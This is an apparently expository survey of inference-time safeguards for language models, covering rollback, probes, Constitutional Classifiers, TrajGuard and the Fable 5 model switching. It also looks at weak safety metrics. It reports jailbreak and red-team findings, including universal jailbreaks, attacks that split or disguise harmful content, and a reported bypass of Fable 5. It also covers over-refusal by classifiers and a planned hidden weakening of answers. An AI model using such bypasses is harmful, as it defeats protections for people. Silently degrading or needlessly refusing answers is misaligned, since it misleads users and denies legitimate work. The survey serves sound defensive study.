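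Reinforcement learning then gave the model 1 point for a safe response or a successful correction, and deducted 0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and 0.2 for a correction that was unsafe, incoherent or unhelpful. Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the share of harmful answers to one set of requests fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by no more than half a percentage point. Those tests rarely call for a deletion, so they don't show how well the text reads after one.

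Most of the improvement depended on the model's ability to delete what it had written. When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion tokens in one trained model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% before training. The remaining improvement suggests that learning to correct harmful text also makes a model somewhat less likely to write it. In an example from *Self-ReSET* (2026), a reasoning model trained to recover from its own unsafe reasoning showed the same effect by refusing a request from the start. The deletion method took about 800 GPU hours of training per model, whereas SafeNudge needs only a small classifier.

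### Prompting a new judgement

At regular intervals, Zhang and colleagues' Any-Depth Alignment copies the response in progress and adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original response, so the check doesn't change what the model writes.

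This version, called rethinking, needs no training and no access to activations. The other version stops at the marker, applies a linear probe to the activations there, and halts the response if the probe detects harm. It needs a trained probe but no extra text. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The first two columns are for responses that already contained 500 harmful tokens, and the last column shows false alarms on XSTest's harmless requests.

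| Method | Refusals, AdvBench | Refusals, HEx-PHI | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Probe at the marker | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model if its response was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |

The original model refused in at most 1.3% of these cases. Asking the model directly worked better than rethinking, but produced over three times as many false alarms. Rethinking also raised refusals by Claude Sonnet 4 to over 95% after 500 harmful tokens. Without it, refusals were already below 25% after 100. Rethinking worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. The probe still worked on that model, so this was another model whose output often didn't reflect information it contained.

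A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to generate one token, so checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to the computation. Rethinking writes up to 20 tokens per check, which adds up to 20% if the checks are 100 tokens apart and up to 80% if they are 25 apart. The probe is therefore better for frequent checks, but only rethinking works with hosted models that don't expose their activations.

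### What the user sees

Holding text back helps keep harmful words off the user's screen but causes a delay. At 50 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer delays the first words by 0.8 seconds, and every rollback causes another pause of that length. The guard's computation adds to this delay, but CARE's delay figures leave it out. The buffer also limits how far back the system can go without the user noticing. If the guard flags something 60 tokens back, the user has already seen it.

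Resets are harder to hide because a model may reset at any point in a response. A service must either hold back the entire response or risk erasing text that the user has started reading. Deleting a short passage is less disruptive, and Sel and colleagues suggest hiding the deletion with a small buffer. If the violation is longer than the buffer, though, the user will still see text disappear.

The correction itself can also be obvious to the user, as Hu and colleagues' own examples show, although they describe their rollback as invisible. In one example, an answer about staged car accidents contains "theyOh, I'm sorry" because the buffer began in the middle of a sentence. The apology then refers to a previous response, part of which the system has deleted. In another, a user asks how to find out where someone lives. The model gives some advice, apologises, gives similar advice, and goes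 through this twice more before settling on a reply. Such breaks hardly affect GPT-4o's overall quality ratings, since most responses need no correction.

A trained transition could make the change to a safe response less abrupt. For models that process images and text, *SafeRI* (2026) trains an add-on to write a short statement, such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe continuation. The training examples place this statement just before the first clearly risky token. During generation, the detector's score affects only the next step, because the model has already computed the current token's logits. The method can therefore redirect the response but can't take back words it has already shown.

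Redirection can also fail. If CARE uses up its retries, it lets the response continue, whether or not it is harmful. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing instead. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares blocking a flagged response with having a model rewrite it safely. As the detector intervened more often, blocking consistently lowered attack success, while the benefit of rewriting depended more on the model. Frequent intervention could also sharply raise over-refusal, even when little harmful output remained to prevent.

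## Classifiers that watch a response and stop it

The simplest defence against a harmful response is to stop it. A streaming classifier reads the text while the model generates it and estimates whether it is harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system ends the response. Until then, the wording is exactly what the original model would have written, so this defence doesn't affect perplexity.

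The drawbacks are blocked harmless answers, responses that break off in mid-sentence, and the extra computation needed to check every response.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's version is the best documented. Its developers start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. The rules might allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many examples of allowed and disallowed prompts and responses, some of them translated or rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers then train one classifier to check prompts and another to check responses. They add harmless queries to the training data to reduce over-refusal. When a new kind of attack appears, they can change the rules and generate new data.

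Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

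In a public demo in February 2025, 339 participants also attacked the system by hand, spending about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held out for five days. Then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all of the questions. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

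### What a small refusal rate adds up to

At a rate of 0.38%, the system blocks 38,000 of every 10 million harmless exchanges. At 0.05%, the rate reported for the 2026 version, it blocks 5,000.

Even a very accurate classifier may block mostly innocent people, because real attempts are rare. Suppose there are 10 million harmless exchanges and 100 serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 95 of those attempts. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks 5,000 harmless exchanges, so about 98% of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. The classifier may still be worth having if the harm it prevents is severe enough, but a block is very weak evidence that a particular user meant harm.

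Blocks are probably also spread unevenly across users, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. Someone who asks for help with cover letters may never see one, while a chemistry student may see several in a week.

### Reading the answer together with the question

Attackers got past the first generation of classifiers by splitting harmful content into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. A classifier that sees only the answer will rarely catch a disguise that makes sense only with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then reads the response alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes it.

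The researchers compared the two designs by paying people to attack them with eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The old design had 13 of these in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation because a larger model had to read the responses.

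### A first stage that escalates

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes any that look suspicious to the larger one, which decides whether to refuse.

When the first stage flags harmless text, it now triggers a little extra computation instead of blocking the user's answer. The developers can therefore set its threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack, even though it also flags plenty of harmless text. In their tests, it sent about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange and the smaller one uses a third of a unit, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

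The whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of that saving. An updated version of the larger classifier, run more efficiently, already needed three times less computation by itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems from 2025 also have two stages. OpenAI's first stage identifies the topic of the text, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts.

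### A probe with a short memory

Since the first stage was now the main expense, the researchers replaced it with something much cheaper. A linear probe reuses activations that the protected model has to compute anyway. At each token it calculates a score

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a score of zero means 50%. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

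When a classifier checks every token, a single false alarm is enough to end a response. Suppose each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm. The chance of wrongly stopping a 1,000-token response is then about 1%, which is twenty times the refusal rate that Anthropic eventually reached.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average score over the last 16 tokens. In a history lesson, for example, every token might score −4 except the name of a poison, which scores +8. Judged by itself, that token would have a 99.97% probability of harm, and the system would stop the response. The average over the window is (15 × −4 + 8) / 16 = −3.25, or a 3.7% probability, so the lesson continues.

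Truly harmful text should score high for many tokens in a row. If every token scores +4 from some point on, the average rises above zero at the ninth token. Smoothing therefore delays detection slightly and lets a few more harmful words through. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

A second difficulty was that each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful response can open with several harmless sentences. If the same opening occurs equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary training pushes the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout it. The researchers instead weighted each position's error in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. This weighting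 penalises the probe only slightly for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful response, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

On about 7,000 exchanges collected from human attackers, the probe did better than the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as the larger one. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which makes it a poor choice for refusing anything by itself. Its mistakes differed from those of the larger classifier, however, so combining the two worked better than either. In the final system, the probe reads everything. When it escalates an exchange, the decision depends on

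0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

### How much the 2026 version improved

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded what it would have refused without refusing it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which would have let more than 99% of those exchanges continue. The combined score would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

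This table compares the four designs. Computation is relative to the first.

| Design | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

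The clearest result is the saving in computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison, much less than the 87% drop Anthropic describes, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic. When the researchers rebuilt the first-generation design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refuses more than either intermediate design. All these rates include any refusals of harmful requests, so the share of harmless traffic blocked should be slightly lower.

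The evidence on attacks is favourable but limited. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. With only one success, the true rate could be between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the old design's rate of 0.019. Paid attackers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the bounty programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

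In the tests on stored attacks, the researchers also counted a defence as successful if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. A response stopped near its end may already have given most of the harmful details. The researchers acknowledge that this way of counting may understate how often attacks succeed.

### Following the path of the activations

Anthropic's probe needs a large set of labelled exchanges, and its second stage needs a specially trained model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both in *TrajGuard*. They observed that a disguised request often looks harmless in the model's activations, but as the model starts to give specific steps, the activations for its answer drift towards those for openly harmful requests. This resembles the late recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

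To measure the drift, they collected activations for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions at the eight layers that seemed most informative. For each group they recorded the average position and the spread. The risk at a token is

risk = distance from the harmless group − distance from the harmful group

where each distance takes the group's spread into account. In one dimension, suppose the harmless group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the harmful group has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A token at position 2 is equally far from both means. But it is two standard deviations from the first and only one from the second, so the squared distances are 4 and 1 and the risk is 3.

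TrajGuard averages this risk over 8 tokens after discarding the most extreme values, then averages across the layers and applies a running average over time. If the result stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and the protected model labels the request and partial answer safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the response ends. Otherwise, TrajGuard resets the risk score so the same passage doesn't immediately trigger another check.

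The researchers tested twelve kinds of jailbreak on four models. The last column gives the results for Qwen3Guard, a trained guard model that they used to screen the prompts.

| Model | No defence | TrajGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% | 9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% | 8% |

TrajGuard did about as well as the trained guard, Qwen3Guard, or better. It added 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna, compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard. The comparison somewhat favours TrajGuard, because Qwen3Guard never saw the responses. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the response the maximum harm score of 5, so the low attack success rates may leave out partly harmful responses.

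On the harmless requests in XSTest, Vicuna already had a false-positive rate of 37%, and TrajGuard raised it by 1.5 percentage points. The rate of under 1.5% in the paper's abstract appears to be this increase, not the total. Without the second check, the model's own verdict, false positives rose by 18.4 points. The activations alone are evidently a crude detector, and the verdict prevents most of the mistakes. With both parts in place, the system called for 6 verdicts per 100 ordinary requests, but 47 per 100 on XSTest.

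TrajGuard typically stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but it took about 86 to stop DeepInception's fictional scenarios, by which time the user could have read a paragraph. Relying on the protected model's verdict is also risky when that model is under attack. Having a guard trained on similar attacks judge the response instead lowered DeepInception's success rate on Mistral from 19% to 6%. TrajGuard needs access to activations, and Liu and colleagues expect it to need recalibration for specialised fields such as medicine or law.

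### Switching to another model

Anthropic's 0.05% figure applies to classifiers that cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, needed much broader classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its output.

When one of these classifiers fires, a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of a refusal, and the system tells the user about the switch. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious. The figure includes justified switches, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%. Still, a developer can tolerate many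 more false alarms when each one gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer.

The loss in quality depends on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough measure of the loss.

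On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Such a large drop suggests many blocked questions were scored as wrong, because switching to a somewhat weaker model would probably have lowered accuracy much less.

Biology shows most clearly how a developer sets the threshold. Growing a pathogen can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon, and people with bad intentions can describe their work as ordinary research. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries diverted, including many that were very likely harmless, so that it could release the model before a more precise classifier was ready. It then rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to a weaker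 model by about 85% in testing. After the change, questions about symptoms and lab results mostly stayed with Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

The reduction came from a better classifier as well as a smaller safety margin, so it didn't necessarily make the model less safe. Anthropic says only that it verified the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research. Without the rates of missed harmful requests before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether it reduced safety, or by how much.

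Developers face commercial pressure to intervene less often. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. By September, according to Axios, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

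Security incidents, by contrast, push developers toward stricter safeguards. A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards led to US export controls, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access to the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the technique had only given access to routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution. If so, the new classifier mainly made an existing safety margin harder to bypass.

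Anthropic has also widened the margin again because its models have become more capable. It did so for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that model's classifiers were more likely to fire than those on Opus 5, but they still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works on the false-positive rate.

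Another approach is to judge the user as well as the request. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This helps a verified laboratory but not a student with an unusual question.

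### Interventions the user can't see

A visible switch at least lets users rephrase the question or go elsewhere. For requests about developing advanced AI models, however, Anthropic originally planned safeguards that would "not be visible to the user", according to the first version of Fable 5's system card, as quoted in a critical essay from Abstract3D. The model would keep answering, but the system would limit its effectiveness by modifying the prompt, steering its activations or using a small amount of fine-tuning.

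The first two techniques, described earlier as ways to make responses safer, are used here to make them less useful. The essay also says that the model would deliberately introduce errors, which the quoted passage doesn't state. Even so, a user who gets a fluent but weakened answer can't tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake. After complaints, Anthropic changed this safeguard so that it switches to an Opus model, as the other safeguards do.

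### Checking after the response

Some classifiers flag potentially harmful conversations for review instead of stopping the response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. A short added instruction prompts it to state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved and how urgently a person should review it. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the results, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens.

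On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier can make mistakes too, so these figures measure agreement more than accuracy. If the system refused whatever it flagged, that false-positive rate would mean 100,000 blocked answers in every 10 million harmless exchanges. Here a flag only marks a conversation for possible review and doesn't change the answer, so anyone who wanted a harmful answer has already received it before any review.

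## What the measurements of safety and fluency leave out

Claims that a method makes a model safer with little loss of fluency usually depend on automatic scores for harm and for fluency. Either score can improve while the text gets worse.

### Perplexity and fluency

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* tested whether perplexity tracks fluency. The researchers used prompts, steering and fine-tuning to make eight models write about set subjects, such as carrots, and had a larger model rate the fluency of the results. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and rated fluency was zero. Some of their examples show why:

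| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The last sentence is well-formed but unusual and short. Wang, Deng and colleagues had already found in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) that short texts tend to score worse than long ones, that repetition improves the score, and that punctuation can change it a lot.

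The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better: its correlation with rated fluency was 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, which gives 0.5 for "carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" and 0.86 for the question about the carrot's sound. But repetition was the main fault in these texts, and a random list of different words would get a perfect ratio. The researchers doubt that the ratio would detect subtler damage.

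Refusals distort perplexity too, because a stock apology is very predictable. Suppose a model's 100 answers each have a perplexity of 6. A safety method replaces 40 of them with an apology that has a perplexity of 1.2, and raises the perplexity of the other 60 to 8. The average falls to 5.3, although every remaining answer has become less fluent by the same measure.

### Comparing two trade-off curves

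*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) plots toxicity against perplexity for several methods, including its own, TIDE. TIDE alters the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens as input to the network. It adds random noise to them 8 or 16 times, has the model write a completion each time, and scores each completion for toxicity. It uses the scores to estimate which direction of change lowers toxicity, moves the embeddings a step that way, and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5. The altered embeddings still correspond to the prompt's original words.

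These results are for GPT-2 Large on 1,199 prompts likely to provoke toxic text. RAD adjusts token probabilities with a reward model, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. DeStein steers activations.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
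| DeStein | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 |

If the two scores are added, the ranking of the methods depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, because toxicity runs from 0 to 1 and perplexity has no upper limit. If both count equally, DExperts has the lowest total, although it hardly reduced toxicity. If toxicity counts ten times as much, TIDE has the lowest total, and if it counts a hundred times as much, DeStein does.

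A better comparison holds one score fixed, as Wingate and colleagues did with their two kinds of prompt. RAD at β = 50 has almost the same perplexity as TIDE but more toxicity, and at β = 75 it has almost the same toxicity but higher perplexity, so TIDE has the better trade-off in both comparisons. DeStein's text is less toxic than TIDE's but has higher perplexity, so which is better depends on how much fluency a given reduction in toxicity is worth.

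The ranking can also change with the decoding settings. The results above use a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks the most likely token. At a temperature of 1 on GPT-2, TIDE had lower toxicity than RAD at β = 100 (0.324 against 0.366) but higher perplexity (13.98 against 12.22). A stronger RAD setting with a perplexity near 14 would show which method is less toxic at similar perplexity, but the published comparison stops at β = 100.

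The choice of scoring model matters as well. Saglam and Kalogerias measured each model's perplexity with a larger model from the same family, then repeated the measurement for the original models with Qwen3-14B:

| Model | Scored by its own family | Scored by Qwen3-14B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.54 | 4.46 | +26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.28 | 4.09 | −4% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.36 | 5.31 | +58% |
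| GPT-2 Large | 4.13 | 5.07 | +23% |

Llama looks more fluent than Qwen in the first column and less fluent in the second. Saglam and Kalogerias take the first column as confirmation that Llama is more fluent. But the first column's figures for Llama and Qwen come from two different scoring models, so they aren't comparable either. Scoring within a family is reasonable for comparing several methods on one model, as the plots do.

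The plots also don't show how long each method takes. On Llama 3.1-8B, TIDE took an average of 9 seconds per prompt and RAD took 1 second. A few difficult prompts needed many more steps, which raised TIDE's average above its median of 3.3 seconds.

### Automatic toxicity scores

The toxicity figures above come from Perspective API, a service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It was built for online comments and gives each text a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the classifier rates the text as more likely to be toxic, not as more severely toxic.

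In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues gave an early warning about relying on such scores. They made a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic by filtering its training data, steering its activations, or generating up to four continuations and keeping the first that a separate classifier accepted. With the last method alone, the share of harmless prompts that produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 5%, as scored by Perspective.

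People who rated samples of the text agreed that detoxification had reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the texts that still had toxicity scores above 0.75 to be harmless. Many of the texts wrongly scored as toxic mentioned an identity. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Part of the cause is that when toxic texts are rare, most of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, just as most of a weapons classifier's blocks are mistakes when real attempts are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 of them and 18 harmless texts, so 17% of its flags are wrong. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts in 1,000, it flags 4 or 5 of those and about 20 harmless ones, so over 80%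 of its flags are wrong. Lowering the toxicity score further would mostly remove harmless text.

The scores also changed over time. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers, reports that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The same update changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. A newer method could therefore look better than an older one just because it was tested later. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this by rerunning every method they compared.

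Jigsaw's Perspective API will stop scoring text after December 31, 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers.

### Text by and about minority groups

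An average score can hide losses that fall mainly on some users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2, three of which act during generation. They measured the detoxified models' perplexity, or how poorly the models predicted the text, on harmless human-written tweets. This is the standard use of perplexity, and because the text is fixed, a model can't improve its score by repeating itself.

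One steering method, PPLM, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi, which reweights tokens using a second model, that ratio rose to almost 400 at the highest strength setting.

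Human raters found the same pattern in generated text. Detoxified models continued tweets in African-American English less fluently than tweets in White-Aligned English, and they changed the subject more often. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity.

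Welbl and colleagues found similar losses when they filtered training data. They also proved that a small change in perplexity is weak evidence of fairness. If a filter passes a text of n tokens with probability at least ε, it raises the text's average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most −ln(ε) / n. A filter that blocked 99 of every 100 texts about female actors would therefore raise the perplexity of a 100-token text about them by less than 5%.

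Later studies confirm parts of this account. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on text in African American English, and often scored the White Mainstream English equivalent higher. Methods that use a reward model to choose tokens could reproduce that preference. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models, and all of them favoured standard English continuations even when the user had written in the dialect.

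But none of these studies repeats the 2021 experiment by adding a safety method to a current model and measuring the loss for each group. There is also some evidence that safeguards can reduce dialect bias. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored version and found that removing the safeguards exaggerated the model's tendency to simplify its answers to African-American English. That result concerns safety training, so it doesn't show what a decoding method would do. Steering can also reduce dialect bias, and in the 2026 study it shifted the models' preference more than prompting or light fine-tuning did. The risk therefore seems to depend on the classifier or examples that guide a method, and GPT-2's figures are a poor estimate of how large that risk is today.

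### Over-refusal benchmarks

XSTest and OR-Bench measure a different kind of loss, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model that reacts only to the word "kill" will refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

Recent models do well on XSTest. Qwen3.5-4B refused six of the 250 harmless requests (2.4%), so a difference of one or two percentage points between methods may be chance. OR-Bench's hard set is more demanding, and Qwen3-8B refused 15.1% of it.

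Scores from different studies are hard to compare. One study reported that the chat version of Llama2-7B refused 35.6% of XSTest's harmless requests, and another reported 20.0% for what appears to be the same model. The studies may have used different system prompts, or judges that treated partial refusals differently. The change a method causes within one study is therefore more informative than the absolute refusal rate.

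Both benchmarks also leave out many of the questions people ask. A virologist's question may contain no misleading word and still be hard to distinguish from a dangerous one. A method could do well on XSTest and still block many legitimate questions like this.

### When the grader also guides the method

Researchers often use a language model as the judge of responses, because human grading is slow and expensive. For the carrot experiments, the researchers also rated nearly 1,200 texts themselves, and their fluency scores matched the judge's on 85% of them. They agreed less on whether a text followed its instruction, which the judge scored more leniently. With prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the judge's safety training often prevented it from scoring instruction-following.

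A more serious problem, which also affected the tests of CARE's rollback, arises when the same model guides the safety method and grades the results. Suppose 20 of every 100 responses are harmful and this judge detects 15 of them. If the system retries until the judge accepts a response, the measured harm rate will be zero. But the judge accepts the 5 harmful responses it misses along with the 80 harmless ones, so the true rate falls from 20% to 5.9%.

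Several of the studies already described have this weakness to some degree. Einbinder and colleagues tested value-filtered decoding on three models, and one of them, a Llama model, also labelled the training data and graded the responses. The competing methods shared a probe, so comparisons between them are more trustworthy than the absolute safety figures.

TIDE is tied even more closely to its grader. It stops when Perspective's score falls below 0.5, and the study's toxicity rate counts prompts with any completion scoring above 0.5 on Perspective. The 0.3% rate on GPT-2 therefore largely reflects the stopping rule. The researchers regraded the same text with another classifier, Detoxify. At nearly equal perplexity on GPT-2, TIDE's toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's according to Perspective, but only 6% lower according to Detoxify. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept a large advantage. Even this check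 isn't fully independent because Detoxify was trained on data released by Jigsaw, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

### Attacks that don't adapt

Researchers test most defences on a fixed list of jailbreaks, many of which were developed against models without the defence. A defence can stop such an attack just by disturbing the conditions the attack relied on, but a real attacker can see that the prompt failed and change it.

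An adaptive test lets the attacker search for prompts that work against the complete system, including its filters and retries. Adapting the GCG search in this way made it somewhat more successful against models that can reset. Outside experts eventually found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers after paid attackers had failed to find one.

An attacker can try repeatedly, even without adapting the attack. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate per prompt should therefore be reported with the number of attempts allowed. A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence of safety, because the true success rate could still be about 3% after 100 independent attempts with no successes.

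A fixed list of attacks is useful for comparing versions of one defence with little effort, as long as the developer didn't also use the list to choose the settings. But it measures protection only against attackers who stick to the list.

### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison would test each method at several strengths and report the results for all of them, using the same original model, decoding settings and graders throughout. It would also report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately. Suppose a test has 500 of each, and the original model complies with 100 harmful requests and 480 harmless ones, for a combined helpfulness of 58%. A method that blocks only the 100 harmful answers would lower this to 48%, and so would a method that blocks only 100 of the harmless ones.

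On the harmless prompts, the comparison would measure fluency and helpfulness separately, with people checking a sample of the ratings. It would also count false interventions, since a method can rewrite a good answer without refusing or making it less fluent. These results should be broken down by dialect and subject where the sample is large enough. On the harmful prompts, a grader that wasn't used to build the method would judge the full responses, including those elicited by an attacker who adapts to the method. The comparison should report both the wait for the first word and the total time, because buffering and slow generation affect users differently.

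The study of value-filtered decoding comes closer to this than most. It gives curves for every method, shows the effects on safe and unsafe responses separately, and measures false interventions and speed. Its main weaknesses are that it reuses the judge, doesn't rate fluency separately, and uses prompts that don't adapt to the filter.

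## How these techniques differ from safety fine-tuning and refusal training

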